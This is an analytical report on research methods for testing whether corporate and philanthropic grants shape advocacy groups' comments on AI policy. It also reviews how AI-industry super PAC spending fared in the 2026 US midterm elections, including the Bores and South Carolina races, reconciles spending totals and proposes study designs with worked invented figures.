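Farrell found that funded groups' writing resembled that year's news coverage more closely than unfunded groups' writing did. The difference remained after he accounted for each group's type, age, assets and position in the network. He treats this as a sign of influence on the news. But similarity alone doesn't establish who influenced whom. Journalists may have borrowed from the groups, or well-connected groups may have been quicker to comment on whatever was in the news.

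### From themes to specific claims

In *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* (2021), Coan, Boussalis and colleagues classified text by specific claims rather than broad themes. They trained a model on more than 87,000 paragraphs labelled by coders, then used it to classify about 4.6 million paragraphs from conservative think tanks and blogs. They also compared the claims of 14 think tanks with the share of each one's funding that came from ten major conservative donors.

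Think tanks that relied more on these donors devoted a larger share of their claims to the supposed unreliability of climate science and scientists, and to disputing that warming was real, caused by humans or harmful. Think tanks that relied less on the donors concentrated on arguing that climate policies wouldn't work. The regression slopes for the three kinds of claim were 0.403, 0.205 and −0.608, which add up to zero because each think tank's shares add up to 100%. A rise in one kind of claim requires a fall in another, so the three results are not independent evidence.

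With only 14 think tanks, one or two unusual ones could also change the slopes considerably. The funding data run from 2003 to 2010 and the texts from 1998 to 2020, so the comparison can't show whether the funding or the claims came first. Coan and colleagues found that claims about harmful policies rose when Congress was considering climate bills. A study of grants has to account for such events, since donors might also give more at those times.

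### Hall of Mirrors

Comments on proposed US regulations are unusually useful for this comparison because everyone responds to the same proposal within the same period. A federal agency generally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before it finishes the rule. It keeps the proposal and comments in a docket, the public file for a proposed rule or request for information. Most dockets are online.

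*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) combined comments on rules from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of grants from corporate foundations. It started with 1,397 large companies, of which 892 had commented on at least one rule and 532 had an identifiable foundation. It also covered about 11,000 nonprofits that had received a grant from one of these foundations and had commented at least once.

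They first asked whether a nonprofit was more likely to comment on the same rules as a company after receiving its money. For every possible combination of company, nonprofit and year, more than 122 million in all, they recorded whether the two had commented on the same rule and whether the company's foundation had given the nonprofit a grant that year or the year before. In simplified form, their main regression was

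same rule = β × recent grant + pair effect + year effect + error.

The pair effect, which economists call a fixed effect, is a separate constant for each pair of company and nonprofit. It accounts for everything about the pair that stays the same over time. For example, a drug company and a patients' charity may comment on the same medical rules every year, whether or not the company funds the charity. With the pair effect included, β measures whether they do so more often after a grant than they usually do.

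| What the regression holds constant | Rise in the chance of commenting on the same rule | Relative to the average of 0.175% |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.167 points | +667% |
| Year, company and nonprofit separately | 0.727 points | +415% |
| Year and company–nonprofit pair | 0.133 points | +76% |
| Pair, plus each side's overall activity each year | 0.080 points | +46% |

Bertrand and colleagues prefer the third version. A 76% rise from an average of 0.175% is still only about 0.31%, but most possible pairs, such as a bank and a wildlife charity, have nothing in common. About 10% of an average company's comments were on a rule that one of its recent grantees also commented on, which is a more useful figure.

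Adding the pair effects reduced the association by almost nine tenths. Much of the raw association between grants and comments therefore seems to reflect selection, in which companies support nonprofits that work on the same subjects. But pair effects can also remove part of a real effect. If a company funded a nonprofit every year, there would be no unfunded year to compare, and the regression could not use that pair to estimate the effect of the money.

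The timing of the grants makes it less likely that a shared interest explains the remaining association. In the strictest version of the analysis, earlier grants were associated with commenting on the same rule, but grants made the year after a comment were not. If a growing common interest had led to both the grants and the comments, one would expect some association with later grants too. The result is also evidence against companies mainly using grants to reward nonprofits after they commented.

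### Did the grantees write what their donors wrote?

Bertrand and colleagues next measured how similar nonprofits' and companies' comments on the same rule were, again using latent semantic analysis. After a grant, a nonprofit's comment was more similar to the company's by 6.1% of a standard deviation, controlling for fixed differences between nonprofit-company pairs.

This is much weaker evidence than the first result. The standard error was 3.5%, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1% to 13% and includes zero. Comparing similar companies and nonprofits that commented to the same agency instead gave an estimate of 3.2%, with similar uncertainty. Grants made after the comments had a smaller association with similarity than earlier grants, but neither estimate was generally significant in models that included both.

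They also checked whether grantees might be using a company's vocabulary to oppose it. They counted the negative words in each comment and found no systematic relationship between a company's grants to a group and how closely their comments matched in tone. This makes it unlikely that grantees were regularly arguing against their donors in similar words. But there was also no sign that grants regularly turned opponents into supporters, which should have brought the tone of their comments closer together. The word list came from research on company filings, so it may not be sensitive enough to detect such a change.

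Finally, Bertrand and colleagues looked for an effect on the agencies. A final rule contains the binding text and a discussion of the comments received. They used only the discussion, because the binding text is too unlike a comment to compare usefully. When a recent grantee had also commented, the agency's discussion was closer to the company's comment by 16% of a standard deviation. Agencies that usually name commenters also mentioned the company 33% more often in these discussions. Accounting for the company's spending on lobbying the agency didn't change these estimates.

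An agency can pay attention to a comment without letting it influence the rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, in which about two thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite comments they reject, especially those from well-resourced groups, perhaps to protect the rule in court. A company may also put more work into its own comment on the rules for which it recruits grantees, and the agency could be responding to the quality of that comment.

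### Comments for sale, or comments facilitated

Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. The first, which they call "comments-for-sale", is conversion, in which nonprofits change what they tell regulators in return for money. The second combines selection with facilitation, as the company finds nonprofits that already agree with it on a coming rule and gives them the means to comment.

They consider the second explanation possible, but it would require an unusual coincidence. The comments of the same pair seem to become more similar than usual after a grant, so the company would have to give at the moments when the two happened to agree most. This argument depends on the similarity result, which is uncertain. The stronger finding, that grantees comment on more of the same rules as the company, fits either explanation.

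They also describe individual cases, and in some of these the funding seems to have changed the recipient's position. The American Association of Pediatric Dentistry had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay. Around the time of a $1 million gift from the Coca-Cola Foundation, it began describing the evidence as "unclear". In Cleveland, a church leader had expressed concerns about an electricity company's plan. In 2016 his church received $100,000 from the company's foundation, and he was the lead signatory of a letter supporting the plan.

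Other documents point to selection, in which funders support people who already agree with them. In a leaked budget for 1994, the Mobil Foundation listed the benefits to Mobil of most of its grants. One grant supported a marine research station in Bermuda, and the budget described its director's findings as "generally quite supportive of oil industry activities". A funder that describes a scientist this way has little reason to change his mind. These cases show that both selection and influence happen, but they can't show which is more common, because researchers and journalists remember them for being striking.

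Even pure facilitation, where funding changes no group's views, can mislead a regulator. If an agency hears from a company and five charities, it may think six independent groups reached the same conclusion. If it knew the company funded all five, it might give their agreement less weight. Funded groups can also produce much of one side's argument without having changed their views. In the British debate over plain cigarette packets, organisations with financial ties to tobacco companies carried out 60% of the 404 opposing activities counted in *Standardised tobacco packaging* and produced nearly nine in ten of the opposing research reports.

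The study covers only grants from corporate foundations, because direct gifts from companies and their executives leave too few records. Bertrand and colleagues suspect that companies would use those routes for the gifts they most wanted to hide. If so, the results could understate the practice. They also found that research and policy nonprofits seemed less likely than others to start commenting after a grant, although this result was only marginally significant. This finding matters for AI because many of the disputed grants go to such organisations.

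Four of the five researchers had already studied donors' motives in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020). Bertrand and colleagues summarise it as finding that companies gave more to charities in congressional districts whose representatives sat on committees that mattered to the companies. A committee seat doesn't change what a local food bank needs, so this is good evidence that politics affected where the money went. It doesn't show that the representatives voted differently or that the charities said anything on the companies' behalf.

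### How much of a change to attribute to a grant

Pair effects compare a nonprofit's writing with its own earlier writing, but that writing might have changed even without the funding. Researchers therefore also need a difference-in-differences comparison with similar groups. In this invented example, a researcher measures how closely two nonprofits' comments resemble a funder's published views.

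| | Before the grant | After the grant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded nonprofit | 0.30 | 0.42 | +0.12 |
| Unfunded nonprofit | 0.28 | 0.33 | +0.05 |
| Difference | 0.02 | 0.09 | +0.07 |

The estimated effect of the grant is 0.07, the difference between the two nonprofits' changes. Comparing the nonprofits only afterwards would give a gap of 0.09, but 0.02 of that existed before the grant.

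The calculation assumes that, without the grant, the funded nonprofit's similarity would also have risen by 0.05, to 0.35. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption, and earlier years provide a partial check on it. If the funded nonprofit had already been moving towards the funder by 0.03 a year and the other by only 0.01, about 0.02 of the estimate would probably have appeared over the next year without the grant, leaving 0.05. Parallel trends in earlier years would make the assumption more believable but wouldn't prove it.

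A nonprofit might also change its writing to win the grant. Suppose it had moved from 0.25 to 0.30 while preparing its application, and the unfunded group had stayed at 0.28. Measured from before the application, the effect would be 0.17 − 0.05 = 0.12 instead of 0.07. If the unfunded group also adjusted its writing in the hope of a grant from the same funder, part of its 0.05 rise would be an effect of the money, and subtracting the full rise would make the estimate too small.

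The funder's views can also change. If the funder adopted the nonprofit's ideas after meeting its staff, their texts would become more similar even though it was the nonprofit that influenced the funder. To avoid this problem, researchers can compare all the nonprofit's texts with what the funder published before the grant.

Finally, an effect of 0.07 is hard to interpret on its own. Researchers could compare it with the similarity scores of groups whose positions they already know. If groups on the same side of a dispute typically score 0.45 and groups on opposite sides 0.35, a change of 0.07 is most of the gap between the sides. If the typical scores are 0.80 and 0.20, it is a small change in vocabulary.

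### What comments on AI policy have shown

Tran and colleagues studied the evidence in comments on US AI policy. They found 40 dockets at ten federal agencies that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. After they removed short comments, duplicates from mass campaigns and attachments such as news articles, 2,664 comments remained. They used language models to find and help classify the sources that each comment cited.

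Businesses cited the fewest sources of any type of organisation. After adjusting for comment length, government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues considered whether companies use public comments to overwhelm regulators with technical information, and found little support for this.

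Counting citations misses some evidence. A company might describe tests of its own model without citing anything, and regulators could still find that useful. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies may also leave the formal evidence to their trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. Counting companies and trade associations together would give a fairer picture of what industry supplied.

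About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, but this share was not reliably different from that of other kinds of commenter. In this part of the analysis, 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55% of self-citation. These 38 were organisations of several types, including 13 civil society organisations.

Tran and colleagues sorted commenters by type of organisation, not by funder. A university centre that depends on a technology company for money counts as a university, and a nonprofit counts as civil society whether its money comes from Coefficient Giving, a company or thousands of small donors. The study therefore can't show whether commenters with the same funder cite the same evidence. That question would be worth asking because earlier research, cited by Tran and colleagues, found that opponents of US tobacco rules relied more than supporters on sources with conflicts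 of interest.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to score AI policy texts by how strongly they emphasise each of five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. A text can score highly on several goals. Carvão and colleagues don't use the scores to judge whether a policy is good or likely to work.

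This instrument could supply an outcome measure for a study of funding, though it doesn't measure funding either. In early 2025, the White House asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan and received more than 10,000. Researchers could score those comments and check whether groups with the same funder emphasised the same goals. The comments cover only one point in time, so researchers would also need each group's earlier texts to look for a change.

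### A study of grant timing for AI

An AI study modeled on *Hall of Mirrors* would combine comments with dated grants from both companies and philanthropies. It could start with Tran and colleagues' 40 dockets, but it should restore many of the comments they removed. They dropped more than 10,000 comments shorter than two pages, and about 2,100 of these did not come from individuals. Those could include short letters of support from charities, which a company or foundation might hope to get from its grantees.

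The study would need a list of each group's grants, with the date of the award and, if possible, the date of the application. A study that relies on corporate foundations may miss the youngest AI companies entirely, because larger and older firms are more likely to have a foundation. To fill the gaps in the record of company gifts, researchers could ask every nonprofit in the sample for its list of donors and report how many refused. They could then repeat the analysis with only the nonprofits that gave complete lists.

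A philanthropy might never comment on a rule, so researchers can't always compare its grantees' comments with its own. They could instead use its published research and its explanations of grants. To treat corporate funders the same way, they should use companies' policy papers and blog posts, and leave the companies' comments for a separate test. All the funders' documents should date from before the grant.

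Text similarity should be only one of the outcomes. Coders who don't know who funded a group should also record its position on specific proposals, such as licensing, liability and a federal law that overrides state rules. The main regression could be

outcome = β₁ × recent company grant + β₂ × recent philanthropic grant + pair effect + docket effect + error.

The docket effect accounts for what responses to the same questions have in common. Comparing the two β values would show whether a group's writing changed more after company grants or philanthropic grants. Researchers should also estimate both values separately for funders that want more regulation and funders that want less. Otherwise, Anthropic and the backers of Leading the Future would count as the same kind of donor.

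The combination of outcomes matters more than any single estimate.

| Pattern around the grant | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Grantees already agreed with the funder before applying and don't change | Selection |
| They comment on more dockets but keep the same positions | Facilitation |
| They move towards the funder's positions and comparison groups don't | Conversion |
| They keep their positions but write about different subjects | Agenda-setting |

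As with the Tarbell fellowships, the best comparison groups would be applicants that the funder narrowly rejected. If a foundation scored applications out of 100 and funded those with at least 70, the groups that scored 69 and 71 should be very similar apart from the grant. If the funder won't identify the applicants it rejected, researchers could use groups that received their first grant from it later. For example, they could compare a nonprofit first funded in 2023 with one first funded in 2025, but only over the period before the second nonprofit applied. Groups that already have the funder's money make poor comparisons because the earlier grant may still be changing what they write. In any comparison, some groups will probably have money from another interested funder, such as Google, and the study will then estimate the effect of one funder relative to another.

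A more basic obstacle is that many groups rarely comment on proposed rules. In *Hall of Mirrors*, the median nonprofit commented on one rule in 14 years, too few to compare its comments before and after a grant. Researchers could add reports, testimony and website articles, provided they use the same kinds of text before and after each grant. Otherwise, if a nonprofit used its grant to start a blog, changes it made to suit a new audience might look like changes in its views.

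The sample would also be far smaller than Bertrand and colleagues had. If changes in similarity vary between groups with a standard deviation of 0.15, a study with 30 grantees and 30 comparison groups would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.08 either side of its estimate, too wide to distinguish the effect of 0.07 in the earlier example from zero. With 100 of each, the interval would narrow to about 0.04 either side. Few AI funders have given first grants to 100 groups that comment on federal policy, so researchers would have to pool funders, and the result might then depend mainly on the largest funder.

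AI could also distort the measurements, because two groups that draft their comments with the same chatbot may use similar phrases even if they have never had contact. If grantees and comparison groups adopted chatbots at the same rate, the difference-in-differences calculation would remove the effect. But a grant might pay for the software, and the grantee's writing would then change for a reason unrelated to the funder's views. Coding positions by hand avoids most of this problem.

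The last step in *Hall of Mirrors*, measuring the effect on government, would be the hardest to repeat in a study of AI. Many AI dockets are requests for information that lead to a report or guidance rather than a binding rule. Researchers could check whether the report repeats commenters' arguments, but those arguments may never become requirements for AI companies.

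## Experiments and election results

An organization can write what its funder wants without persuading anyone. Researchers can test whether a message changes minds by showing it to some people chosen at random and not to others. The two groups should otherwise be alike, so a later difference in their opinions is probably due to the message.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

According to the distraction argument, talk of extinction draws concern away from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

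Three groups of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about AI catastrophes, another about present harms such as bias, and the third about AI's benefits. A fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

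| Effect of reading the extinction headlines | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

*Statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

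The headlines made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not reliably reduce their concern about present harms. The only result that supports the distraction argument is the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). Study 3 did not reproduce the drop. Its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, which rules out a drop as large as Study 2's but not a small one.

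Ratings are also a weak test of distraction, because a participant can rate both dangers highly, while a minister with time for only one AI bill has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

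Five headlines read once are a poor substitute for years of campaigning. Suppose one set of headlines raises concern by 0.25 points and half of the effect wears off each week. Four weeks later, less than 0.02 points would remain. But if people read a new set every week, the effects would add up to

0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + … = 0.5 points

for as long as the campaign lasted. A single exposure can therefore overstate the lasting effect of a message and understate the effect of repeating it. Participants had also lived through a year of public warnings about extinction before the first study, so the experiments measured what five more headlines added. Outside an experiment, people choose what to read and hear replies from the other side. A longer study could send the same people messages for several months, vary how many they got, include opposing messages, and question everyone again a month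 after the last one.

Campaigners also run experiments to find out which messages work. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work at campaign and policy groups, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation. They report that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. Their argument is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's results, since people can believe that AI could cause a catastrophe without doing anything about it. Their findings also suggest that a donor who only wanted to alarm the public would do better to pay for messages about unemployment.

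### Naming the funder

The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiment looked like news and named no sponsor. No well-known experiment has tested whether changing the named funder of a message about AI risk changes how people respond to it, so the best evidence comes from studies of medicine and political advertising.

*A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim and colleagues, 2012) sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, and 269 replied. The summaries varied at random in the quality of the trial and in whether they named a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health or no funder. Doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug when the summary named a drug company as the funder, with an odds ratio of 0.68 compared with naming no funder and 0.52 compared with naming the National Institutes of Health.

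Doctors discounted rigorous company-funded trials about as much as weak ones, so disclosing the funding made them more suspicious but no better at telling good evidence from bad. A label naming Anthropic or Coefficient Giving might likewise lead readers to discount a sound finding about AI.

Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015), in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, found that political attack ads from unfamiliar groups were more persuasive than those from candidates, and that information about the groups' donors could remove this advantage. The result matters for AI because both main networks advertise under names that reveal little. Wieder, in *'I got crushed'*, gives the examples of Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC and Leading the Future's American Mission.

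An AI version could use a real advertisement. Suppose that support for a federal law overriding state AI laws is 40% among people who see no advertisement, 46% among people who see one from "American Mission", and 43% among people who also learn that OpenAI's president and investors in the company paid for it. The advertisement alone would raise support by 6 points, and naming the donors would remove half of that increase. With 1,000 people in each group, the confidence interval would extend more than 4 points either side of the 3-point difference, so the study would need well over 2,000 people in each group. Researchers should run the same test on an advertisement from the Public First network, naming its donors, and on a foundation-funded message.

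### Two defeats in the 2026 midterms

The midterm elections had real voters and consequences, but the money was not assigned at random. Super PACs chose which races to spend on, often with a good idea of who would win.

Earlier experiments suggest the money was most likely to matter in primaries. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact had an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose in general elections. Persuasion is easier in primaries, where voters can't simply follow their party. AI money went mainly to primaries. The two main networks spent $50.7 million on them, and Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

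About 42% of the money spent on primaries went to the Democratic contest in New York's 12th District. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, and that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

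The side that spent more lost, but this doesn't mean that the money was useless. Bores's share of the vote was

share without the money − effect of the attacks + effect of the support,

and the election revealed only the total. If he would have won 30% without any AI money, the attacks might have cost him 6 points and the support gained him 8. Both campaigns might also have done nothing. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* reported before the vote that the messages seemed mainly to have raised his profile in a crowded field. He finished a close second, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026).

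Even if the attacks defeated Bores, the candidate who beat him also supported AI safety. Both networks may have cared more about the symbolism of the result. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that Bores's backers wanted to be able to say "they elected a vocal AI regulation champion".

The largest spending on a competitive general election race was in South Carolina, where super PACs linked to Leading the Future backed Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress and took Senate seats from Republicans in six other states. One of these was Kansas, where AI groups had spent only $81,000. A national swing to the Democrats therefore explains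 Graham's defeat more simply than anything about AI does, though the money may have been wasted, or may even have helped Andrews by giving her an issue. A better estimate of the money's effect would compare the swing in South Carolina with the swing in similar states where AI groups spent little.

Public First's results need the same caution. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that Public First's network spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who lost his seat. It also spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, but he lost in November. The national swing could explain both defeats, so neither shows whether the network's money worked.

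### Reconciling the spending totals

Published figures for AI election spending range from about $43 million to $250 million. The figures differ mostly because people counted at different times and included different things.

| Total | When | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| $43.3 million | June | AI super PACs, congressional races | Michigan Public |
| More than $50 million | Late June | AI-related super PACs | Fortune |
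| $55.5 million | August | AI-focused PACs, federal races | *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* |
| $50.7 million | October | The two main networks, primaries only | Sledge |
| $79 million | November | AI super PACs, 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| $250 million | November | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs | White |

The last two figures are consistent, since cryptocurrency groups spent about $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI. CNBC reported, in an article that the Office of Rep. Lieu reproduces, that AI groups had raised more than $200 million by the end of June and spent $44 million. In July, Stan described AI spending as being in the hundreds of millions, which fits the money raised better than the money spent.

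White says that nearly three quarters of the money went to competitive races, while Sledge puts the share at 5%. The figures differ partly because White combines AI and cryptocurrency money, including $64 million that cryptocurrency groups spent on one Senate race in Ohio. Sledge counts only AI money, and his total includes the primaries.

Sources also differ on the totals for single races. Sledge reports $21.3 million for the Bores race. Subtracting Leading the Future's share leaves about $13 million for Public First, less than the $15 million Stan reports. The August article gives nearly $19 million in support of Bores, but it counts three PACs. For South Carolina, Stan reports $4.8 million and White nearly $4.1 million. Neither difference changes which side spent more.

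### Why win rates mislead

By July, 25 of the 26 candidates (96%) whom Leading the Future had supported in completed primaries had won, according to the CNBC article. Public First's candidates had won 10 of 11 (91%). The networks want opposite policies, so these figures can't both show that voters prefer the sponsors' policies. Both networks could win nearly everywhere because they rarely opposed each other. When Fortune reported on the Bores race in June, it was the only race in which they had done so.

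A super PAC can also raise its win rate by backing candidates who are almost certain to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*, shows how this worked for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network whose methods the AI groups copied. Fairshake advertised 86 wins in 93 races (92%). By White's slightly different count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

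Suppose Fairshake's money had no effect, and it chose sides in the competitive races by tossing a coin. It would expect to win

74 + (18 × 0.5) = 83 of 92 races, or 90%.

Fairshake's actual win rate by White's count was 84 of 92, or 91%, which is about what a super PAC with no influence would achieve. But its 10 wins in 18 competitive races don't prove that the money failed. If Fairshake had picked underdogs with a 30% chance each, only five or six would have been expected to win without its help.

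Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. White argues that this kind of spending rewards loyalty as well as improving the win rate. It may earn a donor a legislator's gratitude even if it changes no votes.

A seat that is safe in November may still have a close primary. Fox News reported that Leading the Future had pledged $1.5 million to three Republicans facing primary challengers in reliably Republican districts in Georgia, Montana and Iowa. Outside money could decide such a primary, and therefore who holds the seat. But President Trump had already endorsed the candidates in Montana and Iowa, so victories there would be weak evidence that the money had an effect. The Montana district was also less safe than it looked, and its general election was still too close to call the next morning.

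Winning advertisements often had little to do with AI. American Mission spent about $372,000 on its "MAGA warrior" advertisement for Chris Gober in Texas. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that the advertisement's closest reference to AI was its praise for his support for investment in technology to "defeat China". Wieder describes one advertisement praising a Utah Republican for her closeness to Trump and another praising an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies. Koltai found the same tendency across more than 300 online video campaigns.

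This kind of campaign can change who sits in Congress without changing anyone's opinion of AI. A vote for Gober was not a vote against AI regulation. Bores's race was a partial exception because an early advertisement against him warned that laws like the RAISE Act would "crush innovation".

### Public opinion turned against the industry

In an NBC News poll cited by Common Dreams, 56% of respondents had a negative view of AI and 38% approved of it. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November, according to Stan. Places that hold such votes probably have more organised opposition than most, so these results exaggerate how one-sided national opinion is.

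Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found Democratic advertisements about holding technology companies to account in 136 federal and gubernatorial races, compared with two advertisements mentioning large technology companies from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against those companies, takes this as a sign that the message wins votes, because campaigns usually test messages before paying to broadcast them. The campaigns may also have copied each other. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) credits anger over data centres with helping the Democrats win. That anger is often about electricity bills and jobs, so it does not measure how many people fear extinction.

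Polls taken before and after the campaign can't show whether the industry's money had an effect, because they don't measure what opinion would have been without it. Suppose negative views rose from 46% to 56% during the campaign. If they would have reached 60% without the money, it reduced hostility by 4 points. If they would have reached only 52%, it increased hostility by 4 points.

Political spending by the AI industry may backfire. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) says that industry groups made AI a more visible issue by spending so much on it. In North Carolina, Leading the Future spent $509,000 helping Laurie Buckhout win a Republican primary. She then lost the general election, during which an advertisement attacked her for having AI super PAC support.

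The same reasoning applies to money on the other side. Growing worry about AI doesn't show that Coefficient Giving or Anthropic caused it, because people also read about job losses and AI agents breaking into computer systems.

Researchers could use television markets to separate the effect of advertising from that of national events. These markets often cross district boundaries, so some people see many advertisements about a race in a neighbouring district, while similar people a few miles away, in another market, see none. If researchers surveyed both groups before and after the campaign, news stories that reached everyone would affect both, and the difference between the changes in the two groups' answers would estimate the effect of the advertising.

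### A test of deterrence

Super PAC spending may also influence candidates more than public opinion, so measuring public opinion could miss its effect. The writer Molly White told NPR that one junior member of Congress would have little influence over AI law. She thought a major aim of the super PACs was "sending a message to other candidates" who might take a side on regulation.

A group can also send such a message with money it hasn't spent. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) described Leading the Future's reserves in July, and the network still had just over $20 million after the election. Counting advertisements would not capture any influence those reserves had.

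Experimental evidence indicates that lawmakers pay attention to political money. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016), a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet local campaign donors, but told only a randomly chosen group of offices that the visitors were donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew they would be meeting donors. The experiment measured access rather than votes, and promises may work differently from threats.

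Researchers cannot ethically threaten randomly chosen legislators, so a study of deterrence has to use differences that already exist. Bill sponsorship is a good outcome to measure because members choose whether to add their names. Coders who don't know who sponsored each bill would first sort AI bills by whether they tighten or loosen rules for developers.

Researchers would then divide House members by how vulnerable they were before Leading the Future launched in August 2025, using, for example, past primary results. Actual spending would be a bad measure of the threat. Super PACs attack people who have already spoken out, so the members counted as threatened would seem unusually willing to speak out.

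These invented figures show the share of members who sponsored at least one bill to tighten the rules in two periods of equal length.

| | Before the launch | After the launch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable to a primary challenge | 20% | 25% | +5 points |
| Secure | 18% | 33% | +15 points |

Sponsorship rose in both groups, but it rose 10 points less among the vulnerable members than among the secure ones. If sponsorship would otherwise have risen equally in both groups, the threat caused that difference.

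Vulnerable members may become cautious about everything before an election. Researchers could allow for that by repeating the calculation for controversial bills on subjects that the super PACs ignore. If vulnerable members also fell behind by 6 points on those bills, only 4 of the 10 points would be specific to AI.

The dates of primaries provide another check. States hold them at different times between March and September, and a member in a safe district has much less to fear once the primary is over. If the threat matters, such members should become more willing to sponsor AI bills soon after their own primary, while colleagues still facing one should not. A general cause, such as an AI accident, would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

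Votes are harder to use because party leaders decide which bills reach the floor, but the Senate has one useful baseline. In July 2025, a month before Leading the Future launched, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have blocked state AI laws. If a similar provision came up again, researchers could check whether the senators who changed sides were those most exposed to the super PACs. They would have to allow for differences between the two texts, since a senator might accept a block on state laws if it came with strong federal rules.

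Public First can make threats too, so the study should estimate each network's effect separately. Its threat should make vulnerable members more likely to support AI rules, or at least less willing to oppose them. If members fear both networks equally, they may avoid the subject. Researchers who counted only bills to tighten the rules would then wrongly attribute the members' silence to Leading the Future alone.

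The House may have too few members to produce a clear result. If 100 members were vulnerable and 300 secure, and individual changes had a standard deviation of 50 points, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 11 points on either side of the estimate, so even the 10-point effect in the example could be due to chance. State legislatures have thousands more members, and technology companies have funded super PACs in several states, including California and Texas.

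The Congress that meets in January 2027 will allow a further test. If legislators feared the super PACs because they seemed unbeatable, the losses in November should have reduced that fear, and vulnerable members should start to catch up with secure ones in sponsoring AI bills. Researchers would have to compare them within each party, because the change of majority will affect what members of both parties sponsor.
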